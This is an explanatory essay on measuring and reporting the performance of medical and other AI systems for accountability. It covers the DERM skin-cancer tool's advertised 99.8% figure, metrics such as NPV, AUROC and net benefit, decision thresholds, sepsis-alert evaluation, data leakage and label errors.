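# Measuring and reporting AI performance for accountability, and why results in real use differ

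## Performance figures and what it takes to hold someone to account

Companies that develop AI systems describe them with performance figures, such as the share of scans a diagnostic program reads correctly, a language model's score on a set of exam questions, or an automated car's crashes per million miles. Regulators use these figures to decide what a company may sell, hospitals and public offices use them to decide what to buy, and courts use them to decide whether a company's claims were true. But each figure comes from a particular test, and the people who rely on it want to know how the system will behave on their own cases, where results can differ for many reasons.

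In early 2025 the British company Skin Analytics won European approval for DERM, software that examines a photograph of a mole or other skin lesion and decides, without a doctor checking, whether the patient needs to see a dermatologist urgently. The company's announcement, *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, reported "a 99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer", compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. The Associated Press put the number in its headline, *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025).

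Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, is very rare in the general population. A program that always answers "no melanoma" could therefore score about as well as one that tries to detect it. In 2003 and 2004, doctors in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein examined the skin of 360,288 adults and found 585 melanomas (0.16%), according to *Skin cancer screening participation and impact on melanoma incidence in Germany* (Waldmann, Nolte and colleagues, 2012). If the doctors missed none, a program that answered "no" for everybody would have been right 99.84% of the time while missing all 585 melanomas.

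The comparison is a little unfair to DERM because British hospitals mostly use DERM to examine patients whom a family doctor has already referred with a suspicious lesion. Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), commissioned by NHS England, covers 33,693 lesions from such patients. About 2.5% were melanomas, so the program that always answers "no" would be right about 97.5% of the time on these lesions.

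A bigger problem with the advertised figure is that it was never an accuracy. Skin Analytics called the same 99.8% a negative predictive value in an earlier release, *AI Shown to Outperform Human Experts for Skin Cancer Detection*, and specified in its overview of the Edge Health study (Skin Analytics, 2024) that it was the value for excluding melanoma. By the time of the European announcement, "negative predictive value" had become "accuracy" and "melanoma" had become "cancer". Explaining the difference requires a few definitions.

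### Four outcomes and the metrics built on them

A metric is a rule that turns a system's results into a number. To compute one, testers run the system on a test set, which is data kept out of its training, and compare each answer with the truth as best they know it (for a suspected melanoma, usually a biopsy result). A yes-or-no question has four possible outcomes. The system can flag a true case (a true positive), flag a healthy person (a false positive), clear a healthy person (a true negative) or clear a true case (a false negative).

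The counts below are invented. They describe 10,000 people, 250 of whom have melanoma, to match the 2.5% prevalence (the share of true cases in the population) in the Edge Health data.

| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 235 | 2,925 | 3,160 |
| System clears | 15 | 6,825 | 6,840 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

Five common metrics follow from these counts:

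- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (235 + 6,825) / 10,000 = 70.6%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags: 235 / 250 = 94%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged: 6,825 / 9,750 = 70%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 235 / 3,160 = 7.4%.
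- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared cases that really are non-cases: 6,825 / 6,840 = 99.8%.

So a system can have both an NPV of 99.8% and an accuracy of 70.6%. The program that always answers "no" has a higher accuracy, 97.5%, but a sensitivity of zero. Its NPV is also 97.5%, which is the fair baseline for the advertised NPV. DERM's gain over that baseline is real, since a referred lesion had about a 1 in 40 chance of being a melanoma and a lesion that DERM cleared had about a 1 in 500 chance.

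"Accuracy" is still the wrong word for it, because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence, and can never exceed the higher of the two. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, pooled the published studies of DERM and found a sensitivity of 96.1% for any malignant lesion and a specificity of 65.4%. NICE, which advises the health service on treatments and devices, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that doctors confirm skin cancer in only 6% of urgent referrals. At that prevalence, DERM's accuracy is roughly 67%.

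Low accuracy does not necessarily make DERM a bad product, because a tool for sending people home has to miss very few cancers and raises more false alarms as a result. Edge Health sensibly concentrated on NPV because the health service wanted to know whether the patients DERM cleared were safe. But NPV rises and PPV falls as a disease becomes rarer, so a reader who sees only "99.8%" cannot tell how much of it comes from the software and how much from the rarity of melanoma.

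Many systems first produce a score, such as an estimated probability of cancer, and flag every case above some decision threshold. Sensitivity and specificity depend on that threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a random true case gets a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) computed an AUROC of 0.91 for a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using a test on 894 women. They note that dividing every estimate by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. Yet a surgeon who followed the new estimates would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation. The AUROC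 measures how well a model ranks patients, and Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUROC is high enough to call a model useful.

### Accountability as a relation

Even a correct and well-chosen number is not enough to hold someone to account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European public institutions in mind, but the definition also fits a company and its regulator fairly well.

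Scholars disagreed about the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some thought that reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. The forum need not impose them itself, since an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it. Bovens also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because publishing something does not mean that any particular body will scrutinise it. By this test, a company that posts benchmark scores on its website is transparent but not accountable until somebody can question the scores and act on the answers. His later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism, and a company could have the virtue without being subject to the mechanism.

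NICE's assessment of DERM comes fairly close to a full accountability relation. Skin Analytics supplied data from hospitals, and a committee questioned the evidence. The committee worried, for example, that in one study a single dermatologist had provided the "true" diagnosis for every lesion without a biopsy, and that the studies included almost nobody with black skin. It then judged that hospitals may use DERM for three years while the company gathers better evidence, with a health professional reviewing the result for anyone with black or brown skin. If the company does not produce the evidence, NICE may revise or withdraw the guidance.

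The forum can use a performance figure to hold someone to account only if it has a defined claim, a standard to compare the claim with, a party who answers for it, and a way to check it. The 99.8% figure is weak on all four.

A performance claim has to state which disease it covers. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all affiliated with Skin Analytics, report that DERM had an NPV of 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers in use from December 2023 to November 2025. The company's announcement shifts from "melanoma" to "cancer", but going by these rounded figures, a cleared patient is roughly five times as likely to have any skin cancer as to have melanoma. The claim also has to state which lesions it covers. About a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway were not eligible for DERM, according to company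 data that NICE cites, for reasons such as being obscured by hair or being on the palms, soles or nails. Claims also change over time. In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) advertised that DERM "finds 98% of cancers", which is a sensitivity rather than an NPV, while launching a version for ordinary smartphones in pharmacies and doctors' surgeries. The evidence for the 98% came from DERM's earlier use, in which staff photograph the lesion through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that the new version does not use.

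The figure used for comparison was the dermatologists' 98.9%. Edge Health took it from two studies, covering 1,714 lesions in total, because their melanoma prevalence (2.7%) was close to that of DERM's patients. All 19 studies of face-to-face assessment together gave 98.0%, at a prevalence of 8.1%. Matching on prevalence was right, but it left a comparison based on little data from different patients. Results were more mixed in a study, also reviewed by NICE, that compared DERM with face-to-face dermatologists. DERM's sensitivity for cancer was 96.0% against the dermatologists' 93.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and its specificity was 45.0% against 77.4%. On those figures, DERM misses no more cancers than a dermatologist does but sends far more people without cancer for further assessment.

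The usual terms for who answers for a performance figure come from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues summarise them. The provider develops the system, puts it on the market and must write instructions for using it. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, and must follow those instructions and monitor how well the system performs. For DERM, Skin Analytics is the provider, the hospitals are deployers, and the patients are the affected persons, who bear the errors and have no say in the design. Performance in use depends on both provider and deployer, because DERM needs good photographs and hospital staff take them. When a melanoma is missed, the cause may be the model, a blurred picture, or a lesion outside the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies for the system. The provider and deployer can each blame the other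 unless their responsibilities were settled in advance.

No single party has all the data needed to check the figure. The provider holds the model, the test set and the history of software versions. The hospital holds the biopsy results, which are needed to compute sensitivity, and Skin Analytics takes £2.30 off its price of £38.20 per referral if the hospital shares them. Even so, McLauchlan and colleagues had a known outcome for only 90,236 of the 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed. A regulator depends largely on what the provider submits, and outsiders can have less to work from. The NICE committee used a full report that, as Walton and colleagues note, contained a considerable amount of confidential data, while the public got a monograph based on it. Patients have the least data, just their own result and perhaps, much later, a diagnosis.

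### Comparing models, deciding to deploy, judging conduct

People put performance figures to three different uses, and evidence that is good enough for one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

Researchers who want to know which of two models is better need to use the same test set and metric for both. A test that is somewhat easier than real use does little harm if it doesn't change which model ranks higher. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that most evaluation in machine learning compares models in this way. They fear that companies will offer the same sort of evidence to meet the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A ranking can't establish that, because the best of five models may still be too poor to use.

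A hospital deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know how it will perform on the hospital's own patients, the consequences of each kind of error, and what would happen without it. Van Calster and colleagues say that good statistical performance alone never justifies concluding that doctors should use a model. The decision also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should do better than dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor could be acceptable at a lower level. The hospital also needs to know what staff will do with the output. In one study at two hospital trusts, the second reader overturned DERM's decision in 40% to 50% of the cases it had marked for discharge. A hospital that keeps such a reviewer will save much less of its dermatologists' time than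 DERM's specificity suggests. Walton and colleagues therefore call DERM's accuracy promising and its effect on patient care uncertain.

Performance figures matter most for accountability when they are used to judge conduct afterwards, because accountability in Bovens's account looks back at what an actor did. A court or regulator wants to know what the provider claimed and when, what the provider and deployer knew at the time, and what then happened. In the invented table, 15 people with melanoma go home reassured although the NPV is 99.8%. Neither figure is enough to establish whether anyone was at fault in a particular case. The court or regulator would have to find out whether the lesion was eligible, whether the photograph was adequate, whether the hospital was running the version that the company had tested, and whether melanomas were turning up among cleared patients more often than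 the company had led the hospital to expect.

That last item is hard to obtain because a patient whom the software clears normally gets no biopsy, so a missed melanoma is found only if the patient returns. McLauchlan and colleagues dealt with this by having a dermatologist review every lesion in their study, a step that autonomous use removes.

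## Choosing the metric, the unit of analysis and the threshold

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four decisions a provider has to make before it can report a performance figure: which metric or metrics to use, whether and how to combine them, how to measure them, and what level counts as good enough. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is partly technical and partly a judgement about which errors matter and who should bear them. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to justify their metrics but leaves most of that judgement to the providers.

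### Selecting a metric

Accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless referral. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit by giving a false alarm the weight c and a missed case the weight 1 − c. If c is one half, the average weighted error per person is half the error rate, so the most accurate model is the least harmful one only if both errors are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, equal weights would make a wrongful imprisonment no worse than a wrongful release. Few people believe this, yet when the researchers had a language model review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024, accuracy was the most common metric at the machine learning and fairness conferences. AUROC was the most common at the health conference.

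Sensitivity doesn't count false positives, so a system that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. A system that flags only the most obvious case can have a PPV of 100%, because PPV doesn't count missed cases. The AUROC covers both kinds of error, but it measures only how well a model ranks patients, and doctors often act on the scores themselves. If a model puts a patient's risk of cancer at 20%, the doctor needs to know whether about 20% of patients with that score have cancer. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies.

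Van Calster and colleagues show how much a model's performance can differ across these properties. In their test of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, 23% more women had cancer than the model's probabilities implied. They then corrected the probabilities to fit these women, without changing the model's ranking of them, and recomputed every metric. They used a decision threshold of 10%, a common choice for recommending the more extensive operation.

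| ADNEX, 894 women | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Cancers observed / cancers predicted | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 69.1% |

The correction raised more women's predicted risk above the 10% threshold, so the model caught more cancers but also sent more women with benign tumours for extensive surgery. Accuracy fell by ten percentage points even though the probabilities were better calibrated. A buyer comparing the two versions on accuracy would therefore choose the uncorrected one, and AUROC would not help because it was the same for both.

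Calibration alone isn't enough either. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a forecast giving every patient the same average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless. For example, telling each of the 894 women that her risk was 49% would have been right on average but wouldn't have helped any surgeon.

Researchers disagree about how much this counts against the AUROC. Some advise against using it for rare diseases, where a high AUROC can accompany a very low PPV. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading, since it was never meant to reflect the harm from errors. Flores, Schiff and colleagues, drawing on the statistician David Hand, have a more basic objection. For a calibrated model, one can read the AUROC as an average of the harm from errors over many thresholds, but the model's own scores determine the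 weight of each threshold, rather than anyone's view of how bad the errors are. Both sides seem right about their own use of the metric. A developer can learn from the AUROC whether a model separates sick patients from healthy ones, but a hospital still has to find out how the model performs at the threshold it will use.

### Combining metrics and pricing errors

Since no single metric covers everything, developers often combine several into one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity), and is high only if both are high. True negatives don't affect it, so the score depends on which answer counts as "positive". The invented program that flags 3,160 of 10,000 people and catches 235 of their 250 melanomas has an F1 score of 0.14. If "no melanoma" were the positive answer, the same results would give a score of 0.82.

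A more general version, the F-beta score, has a parameter β that shifts the emphasis towards sensitivity or PPV. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the effect of β is not linear. Even a developer who knew exactly how much worse a missed melanoma was than a false alarm would have trouble choosing the right β, and an auditor would have more trouble inferring that judgement from the score.

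Van Calster and colleagues apply two tests to performance metrics. Wrong probabilities must not score better than the correct ones on average, and the metric must either measure only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of errors. Of the 32 metrics covered in the published version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), only F1 fails both tests.

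One can also put a price on errors and say openly what it is. The metric that Van Calster and colleagues recommend for this is net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of patients and t is the decision threshold. The threshold determines how much weight a false positive gets relative to a true positive. A surgeon who performs extensive surgery whenever the risk of cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

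At that threshold the uncorrected ADNEX flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without, which gives a net benefit of 0.443. Extensive surgery for all 894 women would give 0.428. Compared with operating extensively on everybody, using the model spares 296 women an unnecessary extensive operation and misses 20 cancers. If missing one cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary operations, those 296 operations weigh as much as about 33 cancers, so using the model is better. If it is as bad as twenty, they weigh as much as only about 15, and operating on everybody is better. Someone who considers a missed cancer that serious should use a lower threshold. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting between 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations per cancer.

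Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that any factor relating the two errors assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. But a hospital that declines to name a factor still applies one, because the threshold of any imperfect model trades missed cancers against false alarms. If the hospital keeps the manufacturer's setting, it accepts the manufacturer's trade-off.

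### Moving the threshold

Breast cancer screening in Norway illustrates the size of the trade-off. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial program on the mammograms from just over a million examinations carried out between 2004 and 2021. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and another 1,812 were found within the following two years. The table shows the results if the program flags the 1%, 3% or 10% of examinations with the highest scores. The last two columns are calculated from the researchers' counts.

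| Share of examinations flagged | Cancers flagged | Flagged without cancer | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,942 (50.6%) | about 6,200 | 39% |
| 3% | 5,215 (67.0%) | about 25,300 | 17% |
| 10% | 6,238 (80.1%) | about 95,500 | 6% |

Going from 1% to 3% catches 1,273 more cancers, with about 15 false alarms for each. Going from 3% to 10% catches another 1,023, with about 69 false alarms for each. The AUROC is 0.92 in every row. Statistics can't determine whether catching one more cancer justifies 69 false alarms, so some researchers have asked the people who would be screened.

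Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, offered 75 patients and 50 health professionals a choice between two versions of a bowel cancer scan. One version found one extra cancer per 5,000 people screened but raised more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms to find the extra cancer, while the median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number offered. Of the 72 patients in the analysis, 27 would not give up finding the extra cancer, however many false alarms this caused.

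I doubt that these answers can be taken at face value.

The researchers told participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 1 case in 500, so 4,250 extra colonoscopies would mean eight or nine perforations for one more cancer found. They showed slides stressing the harms to the 47 participants who had at first refused to trade, and 16 changed their minds.

Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*. They asked 250 women to choose between two tests and no screening, and the women would accept about 205 false positives to avoid one death. The figures are not directly comparable, because finding a cancer is not the same as preventing a death and a false alarm leads to different procedures in each case. Still, women fairly consistently accepted more false alarms in exchange for greater sensitivity.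 Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* also wanted a highly sensitive setting, even after hearing that it would cause more false alarms.

A public body can state its threshold and give reasons for it, so that people who disagree can challenge it. NICE based its guideline on suspected cancer on a positive predictive value (PPV) of 3%. If a patient's symptoms carry at least that risk of cancer, a doctor should generally refer the patient urgently. At exactly 3%, this means investigating about 32 people without cancer for each person who has it. The committee wanted a threshold below 5% to improve diagnosis, and settled on 3% after considering the financial costs and clinical drawbacks of going lower. It used a threshold below 3% for children and young people but did not give a figure.

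### Measuring: which patients, and what counts as one trial

Even with the metric and threshold fixed, the result depends on which test set the developer picks and how it computes confidence intervals, which express how far chance could have shifted the figure. It also depends on what the developer counts as a case. The Norwegian program had an AUROC of 0.974 when Hovda and colleagues counted only the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and 0.92 when they added the cancers that surfaced later. The higher figure partly measures the program's agreement with the radiologists.

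The mix of patients matters most for PPV. Suppose that a hospital uses a system on N people. The number of true cases is prev × N, and the system flags sens × prev × N of them. The number of non-cases is (1 − prev) × N, and the system wrongly flags (1 − spec) × (1 − prev) × N of them. PPV is the first of these flagged groups divided by both together, and N cancels out:

PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec)(1 − prev))

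Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) provide figures to put into the formula in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the American company Epic builds into its hospital record software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their data cover 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals in the Boston area, all part of the Tufts Medicine system, between August and October 2024. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them (3.3%). At an alert threshold of 25 on the model's scale of 0 to 100, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%. So:

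PPV = (0.62 × 0.033) / (0.62 × 0.033 + 0.124 × 0.967) = 0.0205 / 0.1404 ≈ 14.6%

Using the unrounded prevalence gives 14.5%, which matches the figure in the study and means about six false alerts for every true one. If 10% of patients had sepsis, the same formula would give 0.062 / 0.1736 = 35.7% for the same software, or fewer than two false alerts for every true one.

This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population, and they may not. Among the Tufts patients over 69, prevalence was 7.0%, which gives a predicted PPV of about 27%. The actual PPV was 13.7%, because specificity in this group was only 67.8%. Patients under 34 had the lowest prevalence (0.7%) but the highest PPV (22.9%), because hardly any of them set off a false alert. The formula shows the effect of prevalence alone, so a hospital also needs the sensitivity and specificity for its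 own patients to forecast its PPV.

In all these figures, each hospitalization counts as one trial. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to respond to alerts as they come, so Tuttle and colleagues computed performance in two ways.

The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, which most readers would call excellent. The prediction-level analysis covered each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour, it compared the highest score of the past two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

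Much of the gap comes from hindsight. Picking the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis requires knowing that sepsis is coming and when, which a nurse looking at an alert can't know. This selection also leaves out any false alerts that these patients set off earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had less time to set off a false alert. The researchers accept that the patient-level sensitivity and specificity each make sense separately. But the two refer to different stretches of time, and the AUROC built from them "does not correspond to any coherent clinical decision problem".

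Hospitals often let staff mute an alert that they judge to be false. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. By their account, patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, and muting it suppresses the alerts closer to onset, when a warning would be most useful. No clinician saw the model's alerts during the study, so nobody observed this happening on a ward.

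Tuttle and colleagues concede that the prediction-level method also has weaknesses. Its results depend on the time windows the analyst picks and are harder to interpret clinically. For example, it counts an alert nine hours before sepsis as false, though a doctor might find it useful. The researchers conclude that neither method is fully adequate and that studies should more routinely report both. They also tested only one regional health system and used Epic's general version of the model, which would probably perform better if adjusted to local patients.

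The figure of 0.62 may well be too low. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reported a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84 with the same eight-hour window. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.75 to 0.85 with a twelve-hour window at four health systems that had tuned Epic's model to their own patients, though the PPV was only 3% to 5%. The averaging may explain part of the difference. The Tufts researchers computed a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay, so their figure doesn't reflect the model's ability to give higher scores at the times when sepsis is more common. For the nurse this matters less than it seems, because nearly all alerts are false whichever AUROC is right.

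### Good enough compared with what

The remaining choice is what level of performance counts as sufficient, which can be judged only against some alternative. For comparisons with human performance, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the human should be an average one or the best, and whether the system has to do better on every metric or just one. DERM, for instance, roughly matched face-to-face dermatologists on sensitivity but did much worse on specificity.

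A reasonable threshold is the performance of whoever would otherwise do the work. A program that outperforms the average dermatologist benefits patients who would otherwise have seen an average one, even if the best dermatologists outperform the program. But outperforming the average is not enough if the program would replace the best dermatologist in the country.

The alternative to an AI program is often a procedure rather than a person. In Norway, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Together they found 76.7% of all the cancers in the study, counting those that surfaced later as missed, and recalled 3.2% of the women for further tests. The program caught 67.0% when it flagged 3% of examinations, so the radiologists found more cancers for about the same number of flagged examinations. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because the women they recalled were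 tested at once, while a cancer that only the program flagged was counted only if it surfaced within two years.

Hovda and colleagues considered a different role, in which the program clears the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores and radiologists read the rest. Sensitivity would be 75.3%, slightly lower than with double reading, and the program would miss 107 cancers that the radiologists had found. A country that is short of radiologists might still accept this in return for having 70% fewer examinations to read. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues agree that a triage tool may reasonably perform below the existing procedure if it directs scarce specialists to the patients who need them most. They also mention reasons to demand more of a system than of the procedure it replaces, such as possible bias and the difficulty of contesting its decisions.

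Sometimes the alternative is no service at all, which can make a mediocre system look good or a good one look bad. A program that is worse than a dermatologist may still help people who have no dermatologist to see. But according to Hall and colleagues, trials have found that existing methods of ovarian cancer screening do not improve survival and cause many false positives. A new test could therefore beat every existing test and still be worse than not screening. Net benefit includes this comparison, since analysts compute it for treating everybody and treating nobody as well as for the model.

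### Whether one headline number can be enough

Buyers could fairly object that this is unworkable. A hospital choosing between ten products wants to rank them, and a provider allowed to report a dozen metrics will advertise the most flattering one. Requiring every provider to report the same metric would at least make products comparable.

Such a number can even account for the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms when nobody agrees on the exact ratio. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. Flores, Schiff and colleagues explain that it equals the average harm from the model's decisions over all possible harm ratios, each counted equally, if the user always sets the threshold to match the ratio. Critics had complained that no clinician would consider most of those ratios, so the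 researchers propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as thresholds from 5% to 20%. They recommend other metrics when the number of places is fixed, as with intensive care beds, because what matters then is how many of the highest-scoring patients are true cases.

But a single number can rank products only if they have all been through the same test. Flores, Smith and colleagues note that accuracy figures from samples with different prevalences are generally not comparable, and Van Calster and colleagues warn against any comparison of models on datasets from different populations. Net benefit has the same limitation, because its highest possible value equals the prevalence. A ranking compiled from the providers' own tests would partly reflect differences between their patients. It would also favour providers that chose convenient definitions. For example, one provider could score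 its sepsis model per patient and report 0.86, while a competitor with an equally good model scored it per prediction and reported 0.62.

A headline number is therefore defensible if someone other than the provider chooses the test patients, the unit of analysis and the range of costs before the results are known. Van Calster and colleagues would still want the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the disease. A hospital may need only the headline number to draw up a shortlist, but it will need the rest to choose a threshold.

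## Test data and statistical uncertainty

After choosing the metric, the threshold and the unit of analysis, a provider has to run the system on a set of cases. The figure can mislead because something is wrong with the cases or because there are too few of them, and adding more cases of the same kind fixes only the second problem.

### Leakage

A test should show how a system performs on cases it has not met before. Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the system during development, or when the system relies on a clue it will not have in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews from 17 scientific fields that found leakage in a total of 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. They also re-examined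 research on predicting civil wars. Every paper they reviewed in which complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, contained leakage, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected it. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports that their running count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

One common form of data leakage occurs when the same person's records appear in both the training data and the test set. Researchers trying to detect schizophrenia from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds. If they then divide the segments at random, the model can learn to recognise a person's brain activity and link it to that person's diagnosis. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, checked 95 papers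 for this error and for a second one, using test data to help choose the most informative measurements. Of the 99 evaluations described clearly enough to judge, 74 contained at least one of these errors. The median best accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without.

Those figures come from different studies, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Racz and Csukly therefore tested the same models on three public datasets, with and without keeping each person's segments together. On the smallest dataset, with 14 patients and 14 healthy people, keeping them together lowered one model's accuracy from 86% to 58% and another's from 97% to 65%. Guessing would give about 50%. On a different dataset, the first model's accuracy fell by only four percentage points, which could be chance.

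*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* shows the mechanism more directly, using a model trained only to tell individuals apart, without any diagnoses. Looking up the diagnosis of whichever person the model named separated depressed from healthy people perfectly (an AUROC of 1). An ordinary diagnostic model still reached 0.96 with a proper split, so the recordings may well contain a real sign of depression, but the leaky test couldn't have shown whether they did.

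The remedy is to split the data by person, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also suggest for melanoma photographs when patients contribute several each. But a developer may not know that two records are related. RVL-CDIP, the standard test for programs that sort documents into types such as letters and invoices, contains 400,000 pages that tobacco companies had to disclose in lawsuits. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. Reshuffling the pages would not help, because copies would again end up in both the training and test data.

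Developers sometimes present a result affected by data leakage as independent confirmation. Several developers of models that answer questions about tissue slides reported "external validation", which means testing a finished system on data from places or times not used to develop it. According to *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), the test they used overlapped completely with cases in the training data.

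Inputs can also contain clues that leak the answer, even when the training and test data share no records. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. In RVL-CDIP, 92% of pages are stamped with an identification code from the lawsuits, and similar documents tend to have nearby numbers. Larson and Leach's classifier, which used only these codes, identified the document type 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

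Some types of leakage affect measured performance far more than others. Roth ran standard analyses on 2,047 datasets, with and without one deliberate error at a time. Using the test data to put measurements on a common scale, a mistake that textbooks emphasise, changed the AUROC by no more than 0.005. Choosing among models by their test results raised it by 0.040 on average. An auditor with limited time should therefore start by asking who saw the test results before the developer settled on a model. However, Roth studied only data in tables, and the losses of around 30 percentage points reported by Racz and Csukly suggest that splitting one person's recordings between the training and test data can distort results far more.

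Test data is safest when someone other than the developer keeps it. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Withholding test data is especially useful for language models, because their training data may include published test questions.

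### Wrong labels and missing cases

Wrong reference labels (the answers a test treats as true) can raise or lower a score, whereas leakage usually raises it. Seven annotators spent about two years reviewing RVL-CDIP for Larson and Leach and judged about 10.5% of its labels wrong. The dataset's original release did not define its document types, so the researchers had to write their own criteria. Another team would classify some documents differently, especially letters and memos.

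If 10.5% of the labels are wrong, a program that sorted every page correctly would score only about 89.5%. The best published score is 98.8%, which a model could reach only by reproducing most of the wrong labels. Models can learn to do this because the training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes. Larson and Leach found that models trained on the original labels used the identification codes mostly on pages with wrong labels.

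When the researchers fixed all the defects at once and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. The wrong labels had lowered the scores more than the duplicates and codes had raised them. The researchers could not have calculated this combined effect by adding up the separate ones, because the defects interact.

Label errors distort test results more when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people have a disease, and the reference labels wrongly mark 10 of the 980 healthy people as having it. A perfect system flags only the 20, but the labels include 30 cases, so its measured sensitivity is 67% even though 99% of the labels are correct. If the system was trained on labels from the same doctors who labelled the test data, the test can instead overstate its performance, because the system repeats their mistakes and these are scored as correct.

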